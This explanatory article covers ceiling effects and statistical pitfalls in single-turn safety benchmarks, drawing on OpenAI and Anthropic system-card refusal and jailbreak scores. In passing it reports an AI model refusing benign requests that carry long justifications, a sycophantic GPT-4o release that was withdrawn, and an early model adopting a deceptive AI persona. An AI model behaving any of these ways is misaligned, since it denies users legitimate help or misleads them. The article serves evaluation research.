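# Ceiling Effects in Single-Turn Behavioural Benchmarks for Chat Models, and Why Multi-Turn Tests Are Harder to Build

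## What a ceiling effect is and why it hides differences between models

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed test of how an AI chat model acts, rather than what it can do. It might check whether the model refuses to help with a crime, or whether it flatters a user who is plainly wrong. The simplest kind is the single-turn test, in which an evaluator sends one user message and grades the model's reply.

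Suppose a user asks a model how to read a partner's private messages without the partner noticing. The model declines to help with secret surveillance and offers to talk about the worry behind the request. A judge, sometimes a person but more often another language model, compares the reply with a rubric (the written criteria for an acceptable answer) and marks it as a pass. The evaluator repeats this with hundreds or thousands of messages and reports the share of passes, called the pass rate.

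By 2025 the leading models passed nearly everything on several single-turn tests, and evaluators turned to multi-turn tests, which grade a model over several exchanges in one conversation. Some use a fixed conversation, in which the user's messages are written or recorded in advance. Others use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the user and reacts to the tested model's replies. In an escalation test, the user's pressure or requests grow stronger with each turn. Careful evaluators also run a matched control with the same simulated user and opening message but no escalation. Multi-turn tests cost more than a list of single messages and are harder to score. Evaluators use them largely for a statistical reason, which is that scores bunched at one end of a scale hide differences between models.

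### Ceilings, floors and saturation

An accountant and a professor of mathematics will both get full marks on a school arithmetic test, so the test cannot rank them, though a harder one could. This is a ceiling effect, where scores cluster at the top of the scale and no longer show real differences. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, as when ten-year-olds take one of the professor's exams and all score near zero.

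A benchmark is saturated when evaluators can no longer use it to tell the best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top models be statistically alike and that their scores be near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, since a new kind of model may still score clearly higher than the rest. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, points out that saturation also depends on which models are compared. A test that cannot separate this year's five best models may still separate weaker ones.

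A near-perfect score may mean that the model behaves well in every situation the test stands for, or that the test contains no item hard enough to make it fail. The score alone doesn't show which. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral, welcome if it reflects mastery but a problem if the test can no longer distinguish between models. The possibility of mastery matters a good deal for behavioural tests, because nobody wants models to fail more often just to keep the scale informative. A saturated test can also still detect regressions, since an evaluator would immediately notice if a new version of a model dropped from 99% to 90%.

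Models with equally high scores can still behave differently. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions. One copy saw only correct answers, while three-quarters of the answers in another copy's training data were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked both whether they would take opportunities to enlarge their own resources or role. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, both copies gave the acceptable answer roughly 95% of the time, and the 1.2-percentage-point gap between them was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the copy with the harmful training gave the acceptable answer to the same questions 30 percentage points less often. Its high score accurately measured its behaviour with reasoning on but was a poor guide to its behaviour with reasoning off.

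For tests of capability, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that models' replies can still contain information about their abilities that saturated scores no longer provide. The researchers kept only items that the models had solved correctly, had a judge compare the transcripts in pairs, and used those comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder items. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. However, the method was inconsistent, failing to beat the baseline in four of ten periods in mathematics and science. Nobody has yet shown that transcripts of acceptable refusals contain similar information.

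### Two models at 99%

Suppose model A passes 992 of 1,000 prompts and model B passes 988. A leaderboard would rank A first, with 99.2% to B's 98.8%, but is A better?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of prompts that the evaluator could have used. Another draw would give slightly different pass rates, and the standard error measures how far they would typically move. For a pass rate p over n prompts it is

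SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which gives 0.28 percentage points for A and 0.34 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.44 points. The observed gap of 0.4 points is smaller than that. A 95% confidence interval (the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about −0.5 to +1.3 points, so B could easily be the better model. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in more than a third of repetitions.

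To do better the evaluator needs more prompts. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level: the test should detect a real gap of the stated size four times out of five, and should raise a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. Miller's sample-size formula, for two models with independent failures, becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

Here that is 7.85 × 0.0198 / 0.000016, or about 9,700 prompts for each model. Miller suggests that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which the evaluator wants to detect a three-point gap. But B is so close to the ceiling that no model can beat it by more than 1.2 points.

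The same arithmetic also works in reverse, to find the smallest difference that is reliably detectable with a given number of prompts. Kaplan puts this at 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 and the 0.84. If model A fails eight of 1,000 prompts, another model would have to fail about 24 for the evaluator to reliably detect the difference.

The standard error is smallest near the top of the scale. Kaplan's instrument, with 30 independent questions, could detect a shift of about three points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, but only shifts of 6.5 to 11 points in models at 85% or 63%. But the gaps worth finding shrink faster than the error. Detecting that one model fails twice as often as another takes about 200 prompts per model when the failure rates are 10% and 20%, 2,300 when they are 1% and 2%, and 23,500 when they are 0.1% and 0.2%.

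Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt, which takes little extra work and cancels out the prompts' shared difficulty. Pairing helps most when all eight of A's failures are also among B's twelve. Only four prompts then separate the models, all in A's favour. If the models were equally good, all four would favour the same model one time in eight by chance, so the gap is still not significant at the 5% level, but about 2,000 prompts would now be enough to establish it. If the two models fail on entirely different prompts, pairing doesn't help.

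Repetition within a test has the opposite effect. A set of 1,000 prompts made up of 100 scenarios in ten wordings each provides much less evidence than 1,000 independent prompts would, because a model that passes one wording will tend to pass the rest. Most of Kaplan's questions come in six paraphrases, and Kaplan treats each question, not each paraphrase, as the independent unit. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large once the calculation accounted for the grouping. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, evaluation scores still mostly appear without error bars. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

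When a model passes every prompt, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right because no finite test can prove that a model never fails. The usual remedy is the rule of three. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of very nearly 3/n. A model that passes all 1,000 prompts in a test could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 bad replies in a million conversations of the same kind. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a model would have to pass 30,000 prompts without a failure. The evaluator also can't distinguish, at the 5% level, between a model with no failures in 1,000 prompts and one with five. These results apply only to prompts like those in the test, not to harder ones.

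### When the judge errs more often than the model

The calculations so far assume a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose a model fails on 0.4% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. Most evaluators would be happy with that accuracy. Among 10,000 replies, the judge flags 36 of the 40 bad ones and about 50 of the 9,960 good ones. The evaluator therefore reports a failure rate of 0.86%, more than double the true rate, and 58% of the flags are false. On a test that the model fails 30% of the time, the same judge would give a reported rate of 27.4%, with about one false flag in 78. The judge is equally accurate on both tests, but the first has so many good replies and so few bad ones that false flags outnumber correct ones.

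A judge of this kind also lowers the maximum score, because even a flawless model would score only 99.5%. Kaplan asks whether a reported rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is a real change. Replacing a perfect judge with the one in this example would produce almost exactly that rise, even if the model stayed the same.

In principle, the evaluator can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-flag rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. Here, (0.86% − 0.5%) / 0.895 recovers the true failure rate of 0.4%. But this requires knowing the false-flag rate very precisely. If it were really 0.3%, the same reported 0.86% would imply a true failure rate of 0.62%, and if it were 0.8%, a rate of 0.07%. Estimating the false-flag rate to within 0.2 points would require checking about 5,000 good replies by hand.

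Kaplan argues that comparisons largely avoid the problem. If the judge makes the same errors on a model before and after a change, the errors cancel in the difference, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. This is right about averages, but the false flags still add noise, which with this judge raises the number of prompts needed to separate models A and B from 9,700 to about 16,800. The assumption of equal errors is also safest in Kaplan's setting, which compares a model with an altered copy of itself. Models from two different companies may word their refusals differently, and a judge could misjudge one style more often than the other. Kaplan did find that the judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. But that figure comes from scoring the same replies twice, so it captures the judge's inconsistency and misses any mistake the judge makes both times.

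Evaluators usually check a judge against human raters, and here too the ceiling distorts the result. Suppose a judge and a person each flag four replies out of 100, and two of those are the same replies. They agree on 96 of the 100, which sounds excellent. Yet two raters who each flagged four replies at random would agree on about 92. Kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

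Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example it is 0.48. If each rater had flagged 50 replies and they had again agreed on 96, it would have been 0.92.

### Claiming that two models are the same

The lack of a significant difference between models A and B is not evidence that they are equally good, because a test of ten prompts would have found none either. To claim that they are, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the models differ by more than a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets the margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that A is better by more than the margin and one against the possibility that it is worse by more than the margin. If the data rule out both, the models are equivalent within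 that margin. A quicker way to do the same check is to see whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin. For A and B the interval runs from −0.3 to +1.1 points, so they are equivalent within 1.5 points but not within 1 point.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to ten models. Forty-seven people had rated the models' answers to 62 questions against expert reference answers. Eight of the models formed a cluster in which all 28 pairs were equivalent at a margin of five points, and 24 were equivalent at a margin of three. All eight were far from the reference answers, so their equivalence doesn't suggest that they are good.

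A five-point margin would also be useless near a ceiling. Models with pass rates of 99.5% and 95.5% would count as the same, although the second fails nine times as often. It is more informative to follow Kaplan and report the smallest margin that the data support, so that readers can decide whether it is small enough. For A and B that margin is 1.1 points. If A's true failure rate is 0.8%, B could still be failing more than twice as often.

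### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is among language-model benchmarks. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches, and kept 60 text-only tests that had usable leaderboards. For each test, they computed a saturation index from the top five models' scores in three steps.

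They estimate the standard error of the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores much as above, but with the square root of the number of test items in place of the number itself. They then divide the gap by this standard error to get a ratio R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error and close to 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), including 14 with very high saturation (at least 0.9).

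That count depends heavily on using the square root of n. The researchers introduced it because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the ordinary n the largest tests would have looked unsaturated almost automatically. But the square root also treats 500 problems as if they were 22. With the ordinary n, the standard error for MATH-500 is 0.7 points and the index falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which is from "very high" to "low" on the researchers' scale. In their sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when the ordinary n replaces its square root.

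The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions of the index. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items, from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. If one test ranks eight models from first to eighth, and another swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on, rho is 0.90. Rho ignores the size of the scores, so it can stay high even when nearly every benchmark changes category. The finding that some benchmarks are far more compressed than others is therefore more robust than the figure of 29.

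The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to perfect. The researchers use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so a benchmark can rate as highly saturated even when its top scores are modest. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test of general ability, has an index of 0.99 with its top models at about 79%, which the researchers interpret as stagnation. The leading models are therefore bunched together on the 29 benchmarks, but only some of these benchmarks have a ceiling effect in the strict sense.

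Almost none of the 60 benchmarks test behaviour. The only clear example is AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built on risk categories from regulations and company policies. TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods, is arguably another, but its index of 0.55 is only moderate. The rest cover mathematics, coding, reading, factual knowledge and similar skills. The study shows that saturation is common among capability tests, but evidence that behavioural tests are also saturated has to come from those tests' own scores.

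### Comparing an old test with a new one

Crowded scores also make it harder to compare a saturated test with its replacement. A correlation falls when the scores span only a small part of the scale, an effect known as range restriction. In the earlier example of eight models, where each pair of neighbours swaps places between the two tests, the rank correlation is 0.90. It drops to 0.60 among the top four models and to −1 among the top two. A weak correlation between a single-turn test and a multi-turn one on a handful of leading models could therefore mean that the tests measure different things, or only that the range of scores is narrow. Telling the two explanations apart takes a wider spread of models, including some that are much worse.

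## How single-turn safety tests reached the top of their scale

Developers publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model, including its scores on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to the top of the scale between late 2024 and early 2026, largely on tests the companies had written themselves.

### OpenAI's refusal and jailbreak tests

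In the card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) described results on its standard refusal set as close to perfect. The set contains requests that the company's policies forbid, such as requests for hateful text or criminal advice, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. An automatic grader measures how often the model avoids forbidden content and how often it answers the harmless requests. For avoiding forbidden content, the older GPT-4o scored 0.99 and o1 scored 1. For answering harmless requests, they scored 0.91 and 0.93, so only the refusal half of the test had reached its ceiling.

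OpenAI had already written a harder set of refusal prompts, on which GPT-4o scored 0.713 and o1 scored 0.92, a gap of 21 points. The two models were only one point apart on the standard set.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes the standard set as relatively saturated and no longer useful for tracking small changes in safety. The new reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored slightly below its predecessor o3 on one category of personal-data requests and above it on another, and OpenAI considered neither difference statistically meaningful. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the set in favour of its Production Benchmarks, a harder collection of mostly multi-turn conversations that resemble real use. Its card for GPT-5.4, seven months later, no longer included standard-set scores.

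OpenAI's jailbreak test took a little longer to reach the top of its scale. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI adapted StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common jailbreaks, by inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its own refusal set. Across four categories of harm, gpt-5-thinking scored between 0.995 and 0.999, and o3 between 0.985 and 0.995. But gpt-5-main, the faster model released alongside gpt-5-thinking, scored between 0.934 and 0.978. On requests about non-violent crime it failed 6.6% of the time, 13 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. The test could therefore still measure improvement in gpt-5-main, though the reasoning models had nearly reached the top of its scale.

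OpenAI replaced its earlier jailbreak test anyway. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a new multi-turn test that draws on red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately attack a model, and reports the model's worst-case performance. Results on this test improved greatly from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and less from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

### Anthropic's two rates

Anthropic's series gives more detail, because the company publishes margins of error and re-scores older models. It begins in May 2025 with the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Testers gave each model tens of thousands of prompts in several languages, with extended reasoning on and off. Some were violative requests, which clearly break the company's usage policy, and others were benign requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition safely at home. An automatic grader measured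 how often the model gave a harmless reply to violative requests and how often it wrongly refused benign ones.

The table below combines those results with later ones from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (2026). A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, has one.

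| Card and test conditions | Model | Harmless replies to violative requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025, several languages | Opus 4 | 98.43% (± 0.30) | 0.07% (± 0.07) |
| Anthropic, September 2025, English only | Opus 4 | 97.27% (± 0.43) | 0.05% (± 0.07) |
| | Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (± 0.29) | 0.08% (± 0.09) |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% (± 0.22) | 0.02% (± 0.04) |
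| Anthropic, February 2026, seven languages | Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% (± 0.11) | 0.09% (± 0.02) |
| | Opus 4.5 | 99.69% (± 0.04) | 0.83% (± 0.07) |
| | Opus 4.6 | 99.64% (± 0.05) | 0.68% (± 0.07) |
| Anthropic, September 2026, seven languages, no system prompt | Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 0.09% (± 0.02) |
| | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 0% |
| Anthropic, September 2026, seven languages, claude.ai | Opus 5 | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
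| | Fable 5.1 | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0.34% (± 0.06) |

Scores from different cards are not comparable, because Anthropic kept changing the test. Opus 4's score fell by more than a point between May and August 2025, when Anthropic re-scored it for the Opus 4.1 card. Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 1.3 points between September 2025 and February 2026, while Anthropic expanded the test from English to seven languages and added prompts about powerful explosives. Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.60% on the English prompts alone, so the added languages account for only about half the drop.

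Comparisons within a single card are much fairer. In September 2025, Sonnet 4.5's lead over Opus 4.1 was statistically significant, although Anthropic already thought the test was becoming saturated. By February 2026, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was 0.05 points, about the size of the margin of error on either score, and Anthropic called the tests nearly saturated. Refusal rates for benign requests had been at the bottom of their scale from the start. Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.02% in September 2025 was smaller than its margin of error.

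Later scores were further from the ceiling. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a new category of prompts on illegal and controlled substances and gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84% for Mythos Preview, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. In the September 2026 card, none of the five models tested without a system prompt reached 98%. No model appears in both that card and the February one, so we cannot tell how much of the fall comes from changes to the test and how much from changes in the models.

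### Why the scores were so high

Scores may have reached the top of the scale because the prompts were too easy. Anthropic's violative prompts in May 2025 were simple and openly harmful, and most of the remaining failures involved requests whose harmful purpose was subtle, as one would expect if open harm made the others easy to refuse. OpenAI's harder set also shows that its standard prompts were easy for GPT-4o, but the o1 card does not explain what made the harder prompts more difficult.

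Anthropic later tested the effect of openness more directly by making violative requests less explicit, and found little difference. Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.18% of these requests, which were all in English, compared with 99.11% of the original English prompts. Three other models scored between 0.2 and 0.4 points lower on the less explicit requests. Either the original prompts were easy for some reason other than openness, or the intent was still easy to recognise in the new versions.

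Developers also use these tests to guide training. While Anthropic was fine-tuning Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, its subject experts passed test findings to the training team, which corrected the behaviour in later versions. By September 2025, Anthropic was running more of its tests automatically throughout training, so that staff could intervene before the final version. The cards contain no evidence that Anthropic trained on the test prompts themselves. But if a team keeps adjusting a model while watching a particular score, that score may improve more than the model's behaviour elsewhere.

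OpenAI acknowledges a closer overlap between training and test data for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as emails. In the GPT-5.4 card, it warns that its prompt-injection tests come from the same data as its training examples, so the scores don't measure how well the model copes with new attacks. This is direct evidence of the mechanism, though for a different kind of test.

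Training a model with a particular test in mind can still improve its behaviour outside that test. For GPT-5, OpenAI trained against a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On a fixed set of test messages, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

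The idea that public test items leaked into the training data has less support. Such leaks do happen. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because its training data included transcripts from that research. But that leak made the model behave worse and had nothing to do with refusal scores. Leakage is unlikely to explain scores on the standard refusal sets, because both companies keep them internal apart from a few printed examples. It is more plausible for StrongReject, whose jailbreaks are public, but OpenAI's cards provide no evidence of it.

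The scoring rule matters more, because a model that refused every request would get full marks on the prompts that ask for forbidden content. GPT-4o came close to this on OpenAI's 2024 test of requests that combine text and images, where it avoided forbidden content 99% of the time but answered only 48% of the harmless requests. The newer o1 scored 96% on both. On the forbidden-content score alone, GPT-4o would have ranked above o1.

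Anthropic's February 2026 results suggest a milder version of the same trade-off. The four models in that card rank in the same order on harmless replies as on refusals of benign requests, with Opus 4.5 highest on both, followed by Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. General caution may therefore explain part of the top two models' high scores on harmless replies. The September 2026 results fit this pattern less well. Sonnet 5 refused more benign requests than any other model when tested without a system prompt, but ranked third of five on harmless replies.

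Jailbreak scores also depend on how the evaluator combines the results of different attacks. When Anthropic ran StrongReject on Opus 4 with extended reasoning off, at least one technique succeeded on 18.21% of the prompts. The three most effective techniques on each prompt succeeded 7.14% of the time on average, and an average over all the techniques could not have been higher. For o1, OpenAI counted only the most effective 10% of techniques on each prompt. Its GPT-5 card mentions no such restriction, so a more lenient rule may have contributed to gpt-5-thinking's near-perfect scores.

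A test set that stays the same while models improve is a reasonable explanation for the high scores on OpenAI's standard set, but not for those on Anthropic's test. GPT-4o had already scored 0.99 on OpenAI's set by December 2024, which left later models at most one point to gain, and OpenAI was still publishing results from it the following August. Anthropic revised its test repeatedly and still had two models above 99.6% in February 2026. Adding languages and explosives prompts did not bring their scores down. The illegal substances category may have been more effective, because it includes requests where a model has to decide how much practical advice is compatible with reducing harm.

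### Whether a saturated test still works as an alarm

A high score may also reflect safe behaviour. The evidence suggests that leading models nearly always refuse a single, openly harmful request, but it is much less informative about requests that conceal their purpose or develop over a long conversation.

Estimates from ordinary use are also reassuring. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the results. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million replies before other safeguards. The conversations represent typical users rather than determined attackers, and OpenAI treats these estimates mainly as a check for regressions.

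Anthropic makes the same argument for keeping its saturated single-turn tests, and the Opus 4.6 card includes an example. Early in training, the model was refusing too many benign prompts. Staff traced the problem to prompts that contained images and reduced it in later training. The final refusal rate of 0.68% does not show this earlier problem, so the published scores probably understate how useful the test was during training.

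Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, shows the clearest regression in a finished model. Without a system prompt, it gave harmless replies to 94.67% of violative requests. Its direct predecessor, Fable 5, scored 96.94%, and Opus 5, the company's most recent release before Fable 5.1, scored 96.34%. The failure rate rose by almost half from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, from 3.66% to 5.33%. This gap is more than twice the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

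The test also helped Anthropic trace most of the gap with Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances. Requests about disordered eating and targeted violence contributed less. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer.

It is debatable whether this behaviour is worse. Many of the replies the grader marked as failures actively discouraged drug use, and Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to see more kinds of possible failure. Some public-health workers might well prefer such a reply to a flat refusal. The score showed that the model had changed, but experts still had to read the replies to decide how much the change mattered.

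The result also depends on the system prompt. On claude.ai, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%. A regression test run only on claude.ai would have shown an improvement over Opus 5, even though developers who use the model without a system prompt would get the weaker behaviour. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another harmless-response rate slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances. The test had detected much the same weakness in two consecutive releases, which suggests that Anthropic either found it hard to remove or tolerated it.

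A more capable model may also score lower than its predecessor, even if it is no more willing to help with harmful requests, because the help it does give is more useful. In May 2025, Opus 4 scored 98.43%, slightly below the older Sonnet 3.7 at 98.96%, and Anthropic attributed part of the difference to Opus 4's greater competence in biology. When Anthropic re-ran the biology prompts with additional safeguards, the safeguards blocked every harmful reply and raised the overall score to 98.76%.

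Small regressions are probably harder to detect than the published margins imply. If Opus 4.6's margin of ±0.05 points is a 95% confidence interval, it corresponds to about 55,000 independent replies. But the test set contains only 6,000 handwritten prompts, which Anthropic ran in seven languages and two reasoning modes. Translations, like paraphrases, add much less information than new prompts would. With 6,000 independent replies, the margin would be about ±0.15 points.

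A refusal test cannot detect faults that its prompts do not cover. A model can get a perfect score for refusing to help with crimes and still flatter its users constantly. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn a newly released version of GPT-4o because the model was sycophantic.

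## Harder prompts and recorded conversations as replacements

In the first attempts to repair saturated refusal tests, developers fixed the user's words in advance. They wrote harder single messages, then moved to longer conversations that they had recorded or written.

### Harder single messages

OpenAI created its "challenging" refusal set, an early fix of this kind, to measure further progress on safety, and scored it in the same two ways as the standard set. It separated GPT-4o from o1 far better than the standard set did, but o1 scored 0.92, so later models could gain at most 0.08.

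Anthropic tried the same idea on a much larger scale for Claude Opus 4.6, using 140,000 synthetic prompts, with 5,000 violative and 5,000 benign in each of 14 policy areas. It then made the violative requests less explicit about their purpose and gave the benign ones an academic setting or a long justification. For example, a plain question about how researchers measure unconscious bias became a question from a graduate student writing a thesis chapter. The harder prompts were all in English, so the fairest comparison is with the English part of the ordinary test.

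| Model | Harmless replies to violative requests: original | Harder | Refusals of benign requests: original | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |

On violative requests, the harder prompts did not widen the gap between the best and worst models, which was 0.88 points on both versions. Opus 4.5's lead of 0.1 points over Opus 4.6 was statistically significant because the test was large, but Anthropic saw no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the replies. The significance may also be overstated, because Anthropic made several versions of each prompt and these are unlikely to be independent.

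The harder prompts did produce one new result that the averages don't show. Extended reasoning reduced every model's failure rate on the ordinary test across all seven languages, but on the harder prompts it nearly doubled Haiku 4.5's, from 0.95% to 1.81%.

The benign prompts separated the models much better, widening the spread from 0.33 points to 8.46, and the order of the models reversed. Anthropic attributes this to Sonnet 4.5's tendency to treat long justifications as attempts to fake legitimacy. In one example, a medical student preparing a hospital presentation asks about the symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declines and cites the detailed set-up as a reason for concern, while Opus 4.6 answers.

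So the spread came back largely because the new prompts also tested how a model reacts to an elaborate explanation, while the original ones tested only its reaction to a sensitive subject. Whether Sonnet 4.5 refuses too much in practice depends on how many real users explain themselves at such length. The harder test also left almost no room for improvement for the newest model, Opus 4.6, which refused only 0.04% of the prompts. Anthropic thinks this rate was lower than on the ordinary test because the harder version was only in English and left out explosives. Language can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of the English prompts in the ordinary test.

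Anthropic used an internal tool, rather than a pass rate, to assess responses to requests in the grey areas of its usage policy. The tool summarised and analysed about 700 single-turn exchanges, and staff then reviewed the findings for trends. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behaved quite differently on these requests, although they were 0.05 points apart on the ordinary violative requests. Opus 4.6 refused to say which demographic groups would suffer most from a nerve agent in public places, a question that Opus 4.5 answered as a matter of emergency medicine. But Opus 4.6 was also more willing to take technical questions at face value. When asked about machining a part related to firearms, it began with general information about milling aluminium, while Opus 4.5 raised the firearms context immediately and gave no milling information.

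A pass rate could easily hide both differences. Anthropic considered the milling information high-level and easy to find elsewhere, so a judge might pass both replies. If it didn't, the two models' failures would partly cancel out. But the review yields no rate, so readers can't tell how common each pattern was, and Anthropic can't use it to measure whether the next model has improved.

### The Production Benchmarks

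OpenAI turned to conversations instead, and introduced the Production Benchmarks with its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an early sign that these benchmarks could separate models. The two gpt-oss models were generally within one or two points of o4-mini on the standard set, but tended to do significantly better on the Production Benchmarks.

A score on the Production Benchmarks is the share of replies that do not violate the relevant OpenAI policy. The table below gives scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August updates to that model. For the August card, OpenAI ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the comparison there is with an "instant" model, which answers with little or no reasoning.

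| Category | GPT-5 Thinking (Nov) | GPT-5.1 Thinking (Nov) | GPT-5.1 Thinking (Apr) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (Apr) | GPT-5.5 (Apr) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version (Aug) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Aug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.706 | 0.790 | 0.822 | merged with hate | merged with hate |
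| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.808 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Self-harm (intent / instructions in Nov) | 0.959 / 0.979 | 0.958 / 0.950 | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Violence (later "gore") | 0.946 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.906 | 0.895 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
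| Sexual content involving minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.922 |

The benchmarks again left room for higher scores, most clearly on harassment and graphic violence. Other categories were at or near the ceiling by April 2026, when all four models in the GPT-5.5 card scored at least 0.990 on non-violent wrongdoing.

Scores from different cards are hard to compare. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.860 on non-violent wrongdoing in November, 0.837 in March and 0.990 in April. In the March card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement in this category, from 0.923 for GPT-5.2 to 1.000 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.2 scored 0.993 in April, which leaves an improvement of less than 0.01. OpenAI re-tests the latest versions of older models, so model updates may explain some of the change, but a revised test or grader seems more likely. By August, OpenAI warned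 that changes to its policies, graders and datasets make scores from earlier cards generally unsuitable for direct comparison.

The categories also appear to be small. OpenAI's tables don't give the number of conversations, but the extremism scores in the cards from April 2026 onwards are exactly what models would get by failing one, three, four or five of 53. If the category does have 53 conversations, GPT-5.5 failed four more than GPT-5.4, too small a difference to be significant at the 5% level. Harder conversations bring scores down from the ceiling, but using so few of them makes the scores noisier than those from a large prompt set.

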